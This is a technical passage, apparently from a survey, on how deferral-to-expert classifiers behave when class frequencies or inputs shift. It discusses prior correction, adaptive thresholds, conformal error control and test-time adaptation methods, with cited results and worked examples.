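The F1 score, a common measure for rare classes, is an example. It equals twice the number of correctly flagged cases, divided by the number of flagged cases plus the number of positive cases. Flagging one more case with a probability $\eta$ of being positive adds $2\eta$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if $\eta$ is greater than half the current F1. Suppose a model catches 80% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives. If positives increase from 10% to 30% of cases, F1 rises from 0.59 to 0.79, so the best cut-off on the corrected probability moves from roughly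 30% to roughly 39%.

Limited review capacity has a similar effect. In the four-group example, the corrected policy defers 38.9% of cases. If the team can still review only 10%, the operator has to raise the effective cost of deferring until only the 72% cases qualify, since the expert's advantage there is 11.4 points instead of 6.9. Even then, four in ten of these cases have to stay with the model. (If a queue builds up, the cost also depends on its length, as it does for KL-PBD.)

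Cut-offs that developers tuned on old data cause a different problem. In *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*, Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018) studied models that decline to answer some cases, without considering who answers them instead. They calibrated a classifier on film reviews, half of them positive, then tested it on reviews of which only a third were positive, using EM to estimate the new frequencies. They aimed to find as many positive reviews as possible while wrongly flagging only 1% of the negative ones. Without abstention, the classifier found 35.7% of the positive reviews. The table gives the percentage found among the reviews that remained after abstention.

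| Rule for choosing which cases to withhold | 15% withheld, uncorrected | 15% withheld, corrected | 30% withheld, uncorrected | 30% withheld, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability closest to 50% | 39.1 | 43.2 | 44.3 | 55.5 |
| Largest estimated gain in sensitivity | 49.6 | 52.4 | 62.3 | 70.7 |
| Cut-offs tuned for each class on old data | 44.1 | 49.3 | 69.8 | 58.7 |

Prior correction does not change how the classifier ranks the reviews, so the differences come entirely from which cases it withholds. The correction helped both rules that choose cases from the current probabilities. With tuned cut-offs, it helped when the classifier withheld 15% of cases but did considerable harm at 30%. A classifier for photographs of cats and dogs showed the same pattern. The developers had tuned the cut-offs for uncorrected probabilities at the old frequencies, so after correction the cut-offs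 selected cases other than those intended.

In another test, Shrikumar and colleagues changed the mix of severity grades in a set of retinal photographs. When the model graded every image, correction raised its agreement with the true grades from 0.732 to 0.782, where 1 is perfect. When the model abstained on the 30% of images on which it was least confident, correction raised agreement from 0.779 to 0.834. The gain was about the same in both cases, so most of it probably came from better answers rather than better abstention. The study did not compare correction with a refit on labeled data from the new mix, so the share of a refit's gain that correction recovered is unknown.

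In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) ran a wider test on 30 medical image tasks. They tuned their models on balanced data, then made the most common class up to ten times as common as the rarest. They recalibrated each model on the old labeled data, weighting each case by its class's new frequency divided by its old one. The calibration included a constant for each class, because temperature scaling alone could not correct the shift. Recalibration reduced the expected cost of the decisions by 25% on average.

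On the 24 tasks with two classes, choosing the more probable class after recalibration was about as accurate as using the best possible cut-off for the new data. The recovered share would be close to 100% if it were measured against that cut-off instead of a refit. However, the conditions were favorable, because Godau and colleagues gave the method the true or slightly altered class frequencies and created the shifts by resampling, so the images within each class stayed the same. Cut-offs tuned on the balanced data did not transfer to the new frequencies, and choosing the more probable class was not the best rule for F1, even with well-calibrated probabilities. Few developers seem to make these adjustments. Only one of 53 research papers that used the same datasets explicitly mentioned recalibration.

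### When the original probabilities are poor

Prior correction recovers much less if the model was badly calibrated to begin with. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a list of options supplied by the user. Jev has no training data for the user's task, so it has no known old class frequencies. The researchers used its average prediction on unlabeled development cases instead, then applied EM.

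Jev's calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy) was 0.271 on posts that might contain hate speech, in test sets with randomly altered class frequencies. EM alone lowered it only to 0.254. When the researchers first recalibrated Jev on labeled development data, the error after EM was 0.071. EM alone therefore achieved about 9% of the reduction that recalibration and EM achieved together. Most of Jev's error did not come from the shift, since it was already 0.279 on the original test data. In a case like this, labels from before the change are more useful than a better estimate of the new frequencies.

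Iqbal and colleagues also set each model's confidence threshold so that it kept 80% of the development cases, then averaged the results over 200 moderate shifts in class frequencies. The share of cases kept changed by at most 1.9 percentage points. Jev's error rate on the cases it kept rose from 20.5% to 20.9% for financial news and from 3.1% to 3.9% for classifying questions by type. The error rate for DeBERTa, a classifier trained on each task, changed by at most 0.3 points. The choice of model affected the error rate much more than the shifts did, since DeBERTa's error rate on the financial news it kept was only 7.9%.

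A frozen threshold may still be unsafe despite these small averages. The shifts went in many directions, so their effects partly cancel out in the average, but an operator faces one particular shift. On the financial news, the average difference between the two models' loss of calibration was only 0.4 points over 2,000 shifts, but the standard deviation of that difference across shifts was 5.4 points.

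### Holding the deferral rate constant

An operator can also let the system adjust its threshold automatically, without estimating class frequencies. The simplest target is a fixed deferral rate. Suppose the system defers a case when its deferral score exceeds a threshold $\tau_t$. Let $d_t$ be 1 if it defers case $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\delta$ be the target rate. After each case, the system sets

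$$\tau_{t+1}=\tau_t+\gamma\,(d_t-\delta)$$

With a target deferral rate of 10% and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.01, the threshold rises by 0.009 after each deferral and falls by 0.001 after each kept case. It stops drifting when one case in ten goes to the expert. The update requires no labels, only $d_t$, which records whether the case was deferred and is available immediately. Alternatively, the system can collect a batch of unlabeled cases and set the threshold so that 10% of their scores are above it.

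*Seeing the Options* (2026) applied the batch method to models that can choose an option or abstain, which reduced the variation in their abstention rates by 61% to 65%. The paper notes that the method sets how often a model abstains, but not how often it abstains wrongly.

Holding the deferral rate constant can hide a large rise in errors. In the four-group example, the original policy defers the cases scored at 40%, which are 10% of the stream, and the model is wrong on 3.0% of the cases it keeps. After the disease becomes more common, the cases scored at 40% make up 16.7% of the stream, so the system has to give four in ten of them to the model to keep the deferral rate at 10%. The model's uncorrected probability for these cases is still 40%, so it predicts "healthy", although 72% of these patients now have the disease. The error rate on kept cases rises to 12.2%.

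Leaving the threshold alone would have been better, with an error rate of 7.5% on kept cases. Correcting the probabilities first would reduce the error rate on kept cases from 12.2% to 9.0%, and the limit on reviews causes the rest of the harm. Using the corrected policy in place of the refit gives the automatic adjustment a recovered share of −242%, ignoring review costs.

The same adjustment works well if only the scale of the scores has changed. For instance, a software update might raise every score by a similar amount while the disease stays as common as before. Holding the deferral rate constant then restores the original policy. Kelly and colleagues faced roughly this situation when they reset their mammography threshold. But a rising deferral rate doesn't show whether the scores or the patients have changed, so an operator needs some labels to know which adjustment is appropriate.

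### Holding the error rate constant

With labels, the system can aim for a fixed error rate. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) presents a simple method for this, based on conformal prediction. A conformal predictor returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. The set includes every label whose fit with the model's output passes a cut-off. The predictor uses past labeled cases to choose the cut-off so that a fraction of about $1-\alpha$ of the sets contain the true label. In a deferral system, the model can keep a case if the set contains exactly one label and defer it otherwise.

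When conditions change, the old cut-off no longer gives the intended error rate. The system therefore replaces $\alpha$ with an adjustable level $\alpha_t$, where a higher level gives smaller sets. Let $\mathrm{err}_t$ be 1 if the set for case $t$ missed the true label and 0 if it didn't. The system then sets

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

With a target of 10% and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, $\alpha_t$ falls by 0.0045 after a miss, which makes the next sets larger. After a set that contains the true label, it rises by 0.0005.

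They prove that, however the data change,

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

The proof relies on $\alpha_t$ never moving far outside the range from zero to one. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the sets contain every label and cannot miss, so it rises again. If it goes above one, the sets are empty and always miss, so it falls. This limits how far the average error rate can differ from the target. With the numbers above, the limit is 181 divided by the number of cases, so it takes 18,100 cases to guarantee an average error rate within one percentage point of the target. A larger step size reduces the number of cases needed but makes the sets fluctuate more.

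Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock market volatility, with a target of 90% coverage (here meaning the share of sets that contain the true value). They examined 12 stocks and showed detailed results for four on which a fixed level had clearly failed. The fixed level failed badly for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. On the four stocks, the adaptive method's coverage over two-year periods varied no more than expected by chance. Their original theory of how closely $\alpha_t$ follows the best level assumed, among other things, that the size of the shift was known. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes these assumptions with a version that adapts to the size of the shift.

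This guarantee is not enough for a deferral system because it averages over all cases, including those the system defers. With two classes, a set that contains both labels always contains the correct one. If the system defers 60% of cases because their sets contain both labels, all the errors fall in the other 40%. An overall error rate of 10% then means the model is wrong on 25% of the cases it keeps.

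The method also needs the true labels of kept cases, which are available for stock prices but not under review-only feedback. If the system updates only on reviewed cases, nearly all of their sets contain both labels, so it records no misses. It raises $\alpha_t$ after every review and defers less and less, until some sets are empty. Updating only on a random 1% of all cases would avoid this bias, but collecting 18,100 labels would take 1.8 million cases.

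*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes a more direct method that uses a recent window of labeled cases. The system measures the model's accuracy at each confidence level, finds the lowest level where accuracy exceeds a target, and lets the model keep cases at or above that level. If accuracy falls as confidence rises, the system merges those levels into one group, and the model keeps none of the cases in it. This method controls errors among kept cases, but the window must again include labels for cases that the model kept.

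A fixed error target also does not account for the expert's accuracy. In the four-group example, the model was wrong on 3.0% of the cases it kept before the disease became more common. Afterwards, its error rate is 3.8% even on the group where it is most reliable. A system held to the 3.0% target would have to defer every case, including those on which the expert is much less accurate than the model. Its overall error rate would be 11.6%, compared with 9.0% for the frozen policy and 7.5% for the corrected one, which is a recovered share of −172%. An error target therefore makes sense as a safety limit or as a warning that something has changed, but the decision to defer should still depend on how the model compares with the expert.

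### Errors in the rarer class

A correct overall error rate can hide a dangerous number of errors in one class. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined this with lung cancer patients. A model trained at one site predicted whether 123 patients in another cohort would die within two years, and 28 of them (22.8%) did. The conformal system released a patient without review if the predicted set contained only survival, and sent everyone else to a human. The target was 90% coverage.

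Deaths were less common in the new cohort, so the researchers multiplied every patient's predicted odds of death by the same constant, chosen so that the average prediction matched the death rate among 31 labeled patients. They used another 31 patients to set the conformal cut-off and the remaining 61 to test the system, and repeated this for 200 random splits. The table gives the averages for the model based on clinical data.

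| | Patients reviewed | Sets containing the true outcome | Deaths released without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 100% | 91.7% | 0% |
| Corrected | 42.5% | 91.0% | 39.0% |
| Separate cut-off for each outcome | 95.6% | Not stated | 1.7% |

The correction more than halved the reviews and barely changed overall coverage, but it released 39% of the patients who went on to die. Of all released patients, 14.8% died, so they were only moderately safer than the average patient. The single cut-off depends mainly on the survivors, who are the large majority. If a share $\pi$ of patients die, overall coverage of $1-\alpha$ guarantees coverage of only $1-\alpha/\pi$ among those who die, which is 56% here. With a second model, based on image features, the correction made almost no difference, because the system was already releasing 41% of the patients who died.

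A separate cut-off for each outcome limits errors within each class. These cut-offs don't need to change with class frequencies as long as the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. If that distribution also changes, the system generally needs labels from the new cases. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a system can always guarantee coverage without labels by including every label in every set, but in a deferral system this would mean reviewing every case.

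Something close to this happened in the lung cancer study. At 90% coverage, the method needs at least nine labeled deaths to set a finite cut-off for that class. With fewer, every set includes death, and the system cannot release anyone. The 31 calibration patients included only about seven deaths on average, and 77% of random splits had too few. With 61 calibration patients, there were nearly always enough, but the system still reviewed 85% of patients. Li and colleagues calculate that 55 labeled patients give a 90% chance of at least nine deaths at this death rate. For a disease that affects 1% of patients, the same calculation gives about 1,300.

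## Test-time adaptation of the model and its effect on deferral

Correcting a model's probabilities for new class frequencies does not help if the inputs look different, for example because a clinic has bought a new scanner. Test-time adaptation changes the model itself, using only the unlabeled cases that arrive during use. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) covers more than 400 papers on the subject, and the large majority of the methods address covariate shift.

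No published study seems to adapt a complete learning-to-defer system in this way. The closest evidence comes from tests of accuracy and calibration, and from selective prediction, in which a model declines some cases without passing them to anyone else. Most of what follows about deferral is therefore inference from that evidence.

### Re-estimating normalization statistics

Many image classifiers contain batch normalization layers, which standardize each feature and then rescale it:

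$$x'=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and the network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ in training. All four normally stay fixed after deployment, so if a new scanner makes every image darker, the standardized features can fall outside the range that later layers were trained on.

In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) recompute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from each batch of new cases and change nothing else. This improved accuracy and calibration on photographs with artificial noise, blur and other corruptions. It worked less well under more natural shifts and gave mixed results for pre-trained models. A change of scanner or clinic is probably more like the natural shifts.

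The main tests used batches of 100 or 500 cases. Statistics from small batches are noisy. If a feature has a standard deviation of 1 across cases, its batch mean has a standard error of 0.1 with 100 cases but 0.5 with four. Each prediction also depends on the other cases in the batch, so a system could defer a mammogram in one batch but not in another.

Streams ordered by class cause a worse problem. Suppose a feature averages +1 for diseased patients and −1 for healthy ones. In a balanced batch the mean is 0, so subtracting it changes nothing. If a clinic reads all its diseased patients together, the batch mean is +1, and subtracting it gives the typical diseased patient a value of 0, halfway between the classes. The layer removes the evidence of disease because every patient in the batch shares it.

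*Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) proposes training a small module before deployment to correct the errors that a skewed class mix causes. During use, the module rescales and shifts each prediction based on the average prediction over a batch and a measure of how far the predictions are from uniform. These inputs come from the original classifier with fresh normalization statistics, because a continually updated classifier would no longer make the errors that the module learned to correct.

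### Minimizing entropy

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) also updates $\gamma$ and $\beta$. It makes the model more confident by lowering the entropy of its predictions, $H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely.

1. For each batch, Tent estimates new values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$.
2. The model issues its answers for the batch.
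3. Tent computes the average entropy of these predictions.
4. It moves $\gamma$ and $\beta$ one small step in the direction that lowers the entropy. These make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and the rest stay fixed.
5. The next batch goes through the updated model.

The rationale for Tent is that confident predictions are more often right and corrupted images tend to produce uncertain ones. On the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the error rate was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with new normalization statistics and 14.3% with Tent. The new statistics alone account for nearly nine tenths of the improvement.

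Tent can also increase a model's error. When a model trained on photographs of house numbers was tested on handwritten digits, Tent lowered its error from 18.2% to 8.2%. In the opposite direction, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Wang and colleagues also cite errors of 0.6% and 45.5% for DIRT-T, a method that trains on the old labeled digits and the new unlabeled ones together. If we calculate the recovered share with DIRT-T in place of a refit and the model's error in place of the deferral loss, Tent's share is 57% in the first direction and −33% in the second.

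The effect on confidence is easiest to calculate with two classes. Let $z$ be the logit, the logarithm of the odds, and $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$ the probability of the positive class. If the logit itself is the parameter and the step size is 1, each step of entropy minimization gives

$$z\leftarrow z+z\,p\,(1-p)$$

A case predicted with 80% confidence has a logit of 1.386. One adaptation step raises the logit to 1.608, or 83.3% confidence, and a second raises it to 1.832, or 86.2%. If the system defers cases below 85%, it keeps this one after the second step, along with every other case that started above about 78.5%, although it has received no new evidence about the labels. The update doesn't use the label, so confidence rises as fast for wrong answers as for right ones.

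Tent changes parameters that all cases share, and Wang and colleagues rely on this to keep the model from simply becoming certain of every answer. But shared parameters can also lead the model to assign cases from a rarer class to a more common one. For example, imagine that every batch has seven patients with a 20% probability of disease and three with 80%, and that adaptation can only add the same constant to every logit. If adaptation minimizes the average entropy with a step size of 1, each step lowers everyone's probability of disease, because the seven outweigh the three. After 15 steps, the model classifies all ten patients as healthy. If the system defers cases when the model's confidence is below 85%, it would defer all ten before adaptation but none after 30 steps.

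### Filtering unreliable cases

EATA, the method of *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022), updates the same parameters as Tent but skips predictions with entropy above 40% of the maximum and gives more weight to those with low entropy. With 1,000 classes this is a loose filter, since a prediction spread evenly over 15 classes still passes. With two classes, the same fraction would admit only predictions with confidence above about 92%. Confident mistakes pass the filter in both settings.

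EATA also skips predictions that closely resemble the average of earlier ones, which should limit the effect of a long run of one class. But in cancer screening nearly every prediction is "healthy", so this filter would discard nearly every case and an operator would need a different one. EATA also penalizes moving the parameters far from their original values, because adapting to shifted cases can severely reduce accuracy on familiar ones. A hospital that replaces its scanners one at a time would have both shifted and familiar cases in the same stream.

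Other methods are designed to prevent false confidence more directly. Nguyen Phuong, Nguyen The Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, lower the entropy of reliable predictions and raise that of unreliable ones. They judge reliability by how predictions respond to changes that preserve an image's meaning and to changes that alter it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes SHOT, which makes individual predictions confident while encouraging a variety of predicted classes across the batch. Encouraging variety could prevent the collapse in the example above, but if nearly all patients really are healthy, it would push some of their predictions towards disease.

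### Averaged teachers and periodic resets

Another approach uses two copies of the model. The student learns from the predictions of the teacher, and the teacher's weights are a slow average of the student's:

$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_n=b\,\theta^{\text{teacher}}_{n-1}+(1-b)\,\theta^{\text{student}}_n$$

Test-time adaptation can update all of the network's weights or only some of them. One approach trains a student model on the predictions of a teacher, whose weights are a moving average of the student's. At each step, the teacher keeps a fraction $b$ of its current weights and takes the rest from the student. The usual value of $b$ is 0.999, so the original weights make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 steps but less than 0.01% after 10,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of the student's past weights, so the student is learning from predictions that carry its own earlier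 errors. CoTTA, which introduced this approach to test-time adaptation, also restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step.

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, found that averaging only postpones the collapse. They ran CoTTA's basic training objective, without its other safeguards, on a sequence of corrupted ImageNet photographs repeated 20 times. The student's average accuracy was 7.9%, compared with 18.0% for an unadapted model and 31.3% for a student whose teacher was frozen at its original weights. Slower averaging, with $b=0.9999$, did better than a frozen teacher over 20 repetitions but much worse over 100. An operator who tests a method for only a few weeks could therefore choose one that fails later.

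Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) propose a simpler remedy in *RDumb*. They use EATA's filters without its penalty on parameter changes, and reset the model to its original weights every 1,000 steps. To test methods over long periods, they built streams of 7.5 million images in which one corruption gradually gives way to another. The table gives accuracy in percent. The short stream has a tenth as many images and is about as difficult as the long stream of medium difficulty.

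| Method | Short stream | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New normalization statistics | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA without the penalty | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb (periodic resets) | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

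Without its penalty, EATA did very well on the short stream but collapsed on the medium and hard long streams. Even with the penalty, it lowered a vision transformer's accuracy on the medium stream from 42.0% to 38.5%, while resets raised it to 50.2%. New normalization statistics gave smaller gains on these streams but never did worse than no adaptation, so they may be the safest starting point for a deferral system that receives large, mixed batches.

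A thousand steps at 64 images each is 64,000 images, so a service that reads 100,000 mammograms a year would reset its model about every eight months. This may be too rare to prevent harm, and the best interval for such a service is unknown. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) instead resets the model when its predictions show signs of drift. On streams of a million images, this raised accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points over fixed resets. Each reset also changes the model's confidence abruptly, so an operator who has adjusted the deferral threshold to the adapted model would have to restore the old threshold at the same time.

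### When higher accuracy makes deferral worse

Suppose a model is right on 80% of all cases. It keeps the 60% on which it is most confident, is right on 96% of those, and defers the rest to an expert who is right on 92% of them. The system's accuracy is then 94.4%. Now suppose adaptation raises the model's accuracy on all cases to 86% but also raises its confidence, so that it keeps 90% of cases and is right on 90% of those. If the expert is right on 92% of the remaining cases, the system's accuracy falls to 90.2%, even though the model has become more accurate.

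The loss comes from the threshold. If the adapted model is right on 97% of the 60% of cases where it is most confident, deferring the rest would give the system an accuracy of 95.0%. Resetting the threshold is enough if adaptation raises every confidence but preserves their order, as in the two-class formula. With shared parameters, confidence can rise more on some kinds of case than on others. A wrong answer's confidence can then rise above a right one's, which no single threshold can correct.

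Calibration tests show that adaptation often inflates confidence. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that calibration error tended to rise as models became more accurate than the original. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the error was 5.3% for the original model, 12.6% for Tent and 8.7% for the paper's own method. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* that Tent tripled the calibration error on CIFAR-10 photographs with a fixed type of noise, so the problem can occur even when the stream is stable. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) attributes the problem to a factor in the entropy gradient that amplifies confidence. Its alternative uses a different measure, called energy, and reportedly lowers calibration error as adaptation proceeds.

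The same problem affects models that match images to text. Test-time prompt tuning leaves such a model's weights unchanged and adjusts the prompt for each image by minimizing prediction entropy over several altered copies of the image. In *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) report that this makes predictions overconfident, regardless of the uncertainty of the individual image. Their replacement objective uses the altered copies to set a target for the prediction on the original image and accounts for the uncertainty of that target. They report better calibration and state-of-the-art accuracy.

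Language models can also learn from their own confidence. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) presents one such method and relates it to Tent. It also describes test-time reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. That reward would cause a problem for KL-PBD, which measures confidence as the number of matching answers out of 20. Training would make 20 matching answers more common whether or not they were right, so earlier reviews at that level would no longer show the model's accuracy there. This is an inference, since test-time reinforcement learning and KL-PBD have apparently never been combined.

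Jointly trained systems have a further problem when deferral is itself one of the outputs, as in Mozannar and Sontag's network. Minimizing entropy over all outputs then also strengthens the decision to defer. Suppose the outputs are 0.35 and 0.20 for two classes and 0.45 for deferral, which implies an expert accuracy of 82%. One step of size 1 on the three logits raises the deferral output to 0.49 and the implied accuracy to 95%, although the system has learned nothing new about the expert. Another step raises the implied accuracy to an impossible 117%.

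The natural test for deferral would be to compare the model's error rate at a given coverage before and after adaptation. Studies of adaptation rarely seem to report this, and studies of selective prediction usually keep the classifier fixed. In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) insist on a fixed classifier when comparing confidence scores, because a better classifier makes fewer errors at every coverage even if the score is no better. For example, if a system keeps cases at random, raising the model's accuracy from 80% to 90% halves the error rate on kept cases without improving selection. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) similarly found that most of the apparent advantage of language models trained to abstain came from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain.

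### Recalibrating after each update

An operator can keep adapting the model and correct its confidence after each update. Doing this with labels requires a representative sample of answers from the current version of the model. Estimating an accuracy near 85% with a standard error of 3 points takes about 142 labeled cases on which the model reports the same confidence. If the operator labels a random 1% of cases and the model updates after every 64 cases, the model changes more than 200 times before the sample is complete, even if it reports that confidence on every case. Recalibration with labels is therefore practical only if the operator updates the model in stages and keeps each version fixed long enough to measure it.

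Nam and colleagues tested corrections that need no new labels. The table gives the calibration error, in percent, of a ResNet-50 adapted with Tent, under either one type of corruption at a time or a changing sequence of corruptions. It omits their results for ImageNet and for vision transformers, some of which are identical across settings and may contain copying errors.

| Correction | CIFAR-10, one type | CIFAR-10, changing | CIFAR-100, one type | CIFAR-100, changing |
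|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature fixed before deployment | 22.7 | 12.9 | 9.6 | 51.7 |
| Temperature fitted to blends of new images | 9.4 | 17.1 | 7.4 | 21.2 |
| Averaging over random changes to the network | 16.3 | 15.4 | 13.5 | 11.1 |
| Agreement across styles (SICL) | 6.4 | 5.9 | 7.5 | 6.6 |

A temperature fixed before deployment can become badly wrong, as the result for changing corruptions on CIFAR-100 shows. SICL, the researchers' method, measures confidence separately for each case. It alters the style of an image (roughly, its contrast and color) 20 times inside the network and counts how often the prediction stays the same. It then multiplies this share by a factor that falls as more predictions stay the same when the image's content is distorted. If 18 of 20 predictions stay the same under the style changes and 2 of 20 under the content distortion, the confidence is 0.90 × (1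 − 0.10) = 81%.

SICL assumes that style is irrelevant to the answer. This is reasonable for photographs of animals but less so for medical images, where brightness or texture may be a sign of disease. It also needs about 40 extra passes through most of the network for each case. Its tests measured calibration, not which cases a deferral rule would keep or how many of those the model would get wrong.

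Deferral provides another source of information for updates. In *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* (2025), an oracle confirms or rejects the model's answers on uncertain cases. On the rest, the model reinforces its prediction if the answer stays the same when random parts of the network are switched off. An expert who reviews deferred cases could provide the same feedback, though a fallible expert would sometimes mislead the model. No one checks the cases the model keeps, so the method could reinforce mistakes the model makes consistently. The paper also reports that average confidence shifted during adaptation, which makes any fixed threshold unreliable.

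### Using the frozen model's confidence

Another option is to let the adapted model answer while the deferral rule keeps using the original model's confidence. Entropy minimization then cannot push a case across the deferral threshold. This requires running two models, and it works only if the original model's confidence still indicates which cases are hard for the adapted one.

This assumption is doubtful when the two models disagree. Suppose the original model gives a patient a 90% chance of being healthy and the adapted model diagnoses disease. The 90% is the probability of an answer the system won't give. Using the original model's probability for the adapted model's answer, which is 10%, and deferring the case would be safer. But if the original model has become useless on images from the new scanner, this would defer most of the cases that adaptation had corrected. Covariate shift can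 also make the original model overconfident, as Nado and colleagues note, so its confidence isn't a reliable basis for deferral.

The closest tests support only parts of this arrangement. Sójka and colleagues showed that a frozen teacher can guide a student over long streams, and that the student can become more accurate than the teacher. The method for skewed class mixes described above also uses the original classifier to correct an adapted one. Neither study tested whether the frozen model's confidence could be used to decide who should answer.

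### Changing only the confidence score

An operator can also leave the classifier alone and use a better score to decide which of its answers to keep. Liang and colleagues use the margin between the network's two highest logits, its raw scores before the softmax. Suppose two cases each have a top logit of 3. The first has one other sizable logit, at 1, and the second has four, each at 0.5. Their highest probabilities are 88% and 75%. If every logit triples, these become 99.75% and 99.78%, so the order reverses. The margins go from 2 and 2.5 to 6 and 7.5, so their order stays the same. The margin could therefore also be useful for an adapted model whose logits have grown, although its threshold would have to change.

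Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from the theoretical result that the best score for deciding when to abstain is the probability of seeing an input among cases the model gets right, divided by the probability of seeing it among cases the model gets wrong. One of their scores approximates this ratio by comparing the input's distances to the nearest training cases of each kind. They report that their scores outperformed existing ones under covariate shift, including on models that match images to text. The method assumes that new mistakes resemble old ones. It also needs the model's internal features, which users of a commercial diagnostic model may not have.

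In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) train a separate selector on artificially altered copies of the training data. The selector learns to reject cases on which the model's confidence is unreliable, while keeping at least a set share of cases. On image classification and lung cancer risk prediction, this reduced the calibration error of kept cases by 18% to 25% compared with simpler rules, averaged over different shares of cases kept. But better calibration does not guarantee fewer errors, and the method depends on the alterations resembling the real change in the data closely enough.

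In all three studies, the developers choose or train the score before deployment and do not update it on the new stream. This avoids the feedback that makes entropy minimization unstable, but it also means the model's answers do not improve. On the medium long stream of Press and colleagues, the original model was right on 17.3% of images and the model with resets on 38.9%. Even with a perfect score, the original model could therefore handle only 17.3% of cases without error, and experts would have to handle the rest.

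## Risks of adapting on unlabeled cases and how to check for them

Prior correction and test-time adaptation change a deferral policy without new labels. Both rely on an assumption about what has changed, and the same unlabeled cases often fit several assumptions. If the operator picks the wrong one, the policy can get worse while the system's estimates still look normal.

### The same inputs with different labels

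Suppose a model labels one kind of image "healthy". In clinic A, 95% of the patients with such images are healthy, and the expert correctly diagnoses 70% of the healthy patients and 70% of the sick ones. In clinic B, 70% of these patients are healthy, and the expert correctly diagnoses 95% of each group. If deferring carries no penalty, the model should keep these cases in A and defer them to the expert in B. But unlabeled cases can't show which clinic the system is in. The images and the model's outputs are the same in both, and the expert says "healthy" in 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 68% of cases in A and 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 68% in B.

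The general argument has four steps.

1. Two environments can produce the same inputs equally often and still differ in their labels.
2. An adapter without labels works only from these inputs and the old labeled data, so it arrives at the same policy in both environments.
3. Some pairs of environments call for different routing.
4. In any such pair, the adapter routes cases wrongly in at least one environment.

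In the example, keeping the cases lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points in clinic B, and deferring them lowers it by 25 points in clinic A. Tossing a coin for each case lowers accuracy by 12.5 points in both clinics, and no adapter can guarantee a smaller loss. More unlabeled cases would not help, because they would look the same in both clinics. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a similar example, in which no amount of labeled old data and unlabeled new data is enough to determine which of two features a classifier should use.

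The only way to resolve this is to assume a particular kind of shift, which rules out one of the environments in advance. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy on new cases can be worked out only if the assumption allows just one possible probability of each label for each input. Assuming label shift meets this condition, and so does assuming covariate shift if the new inputs lie within the range of the old ones. But the two assumptions give different results for the same data.

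The earlier model flags 80% of diseased and 10% of healthy patients, and the share of patients it flags rises from 17% to 31%. Under label shift, 30% of patients now have the disease and the model's error rate is 13%. Under covariate shift, if the flag is the system's only information about a patient, a flagged patient still has a 47% chance of disease and an unflagged patient 2.4%. Only 16% of patients then have the disease, and the error rate is 18%.

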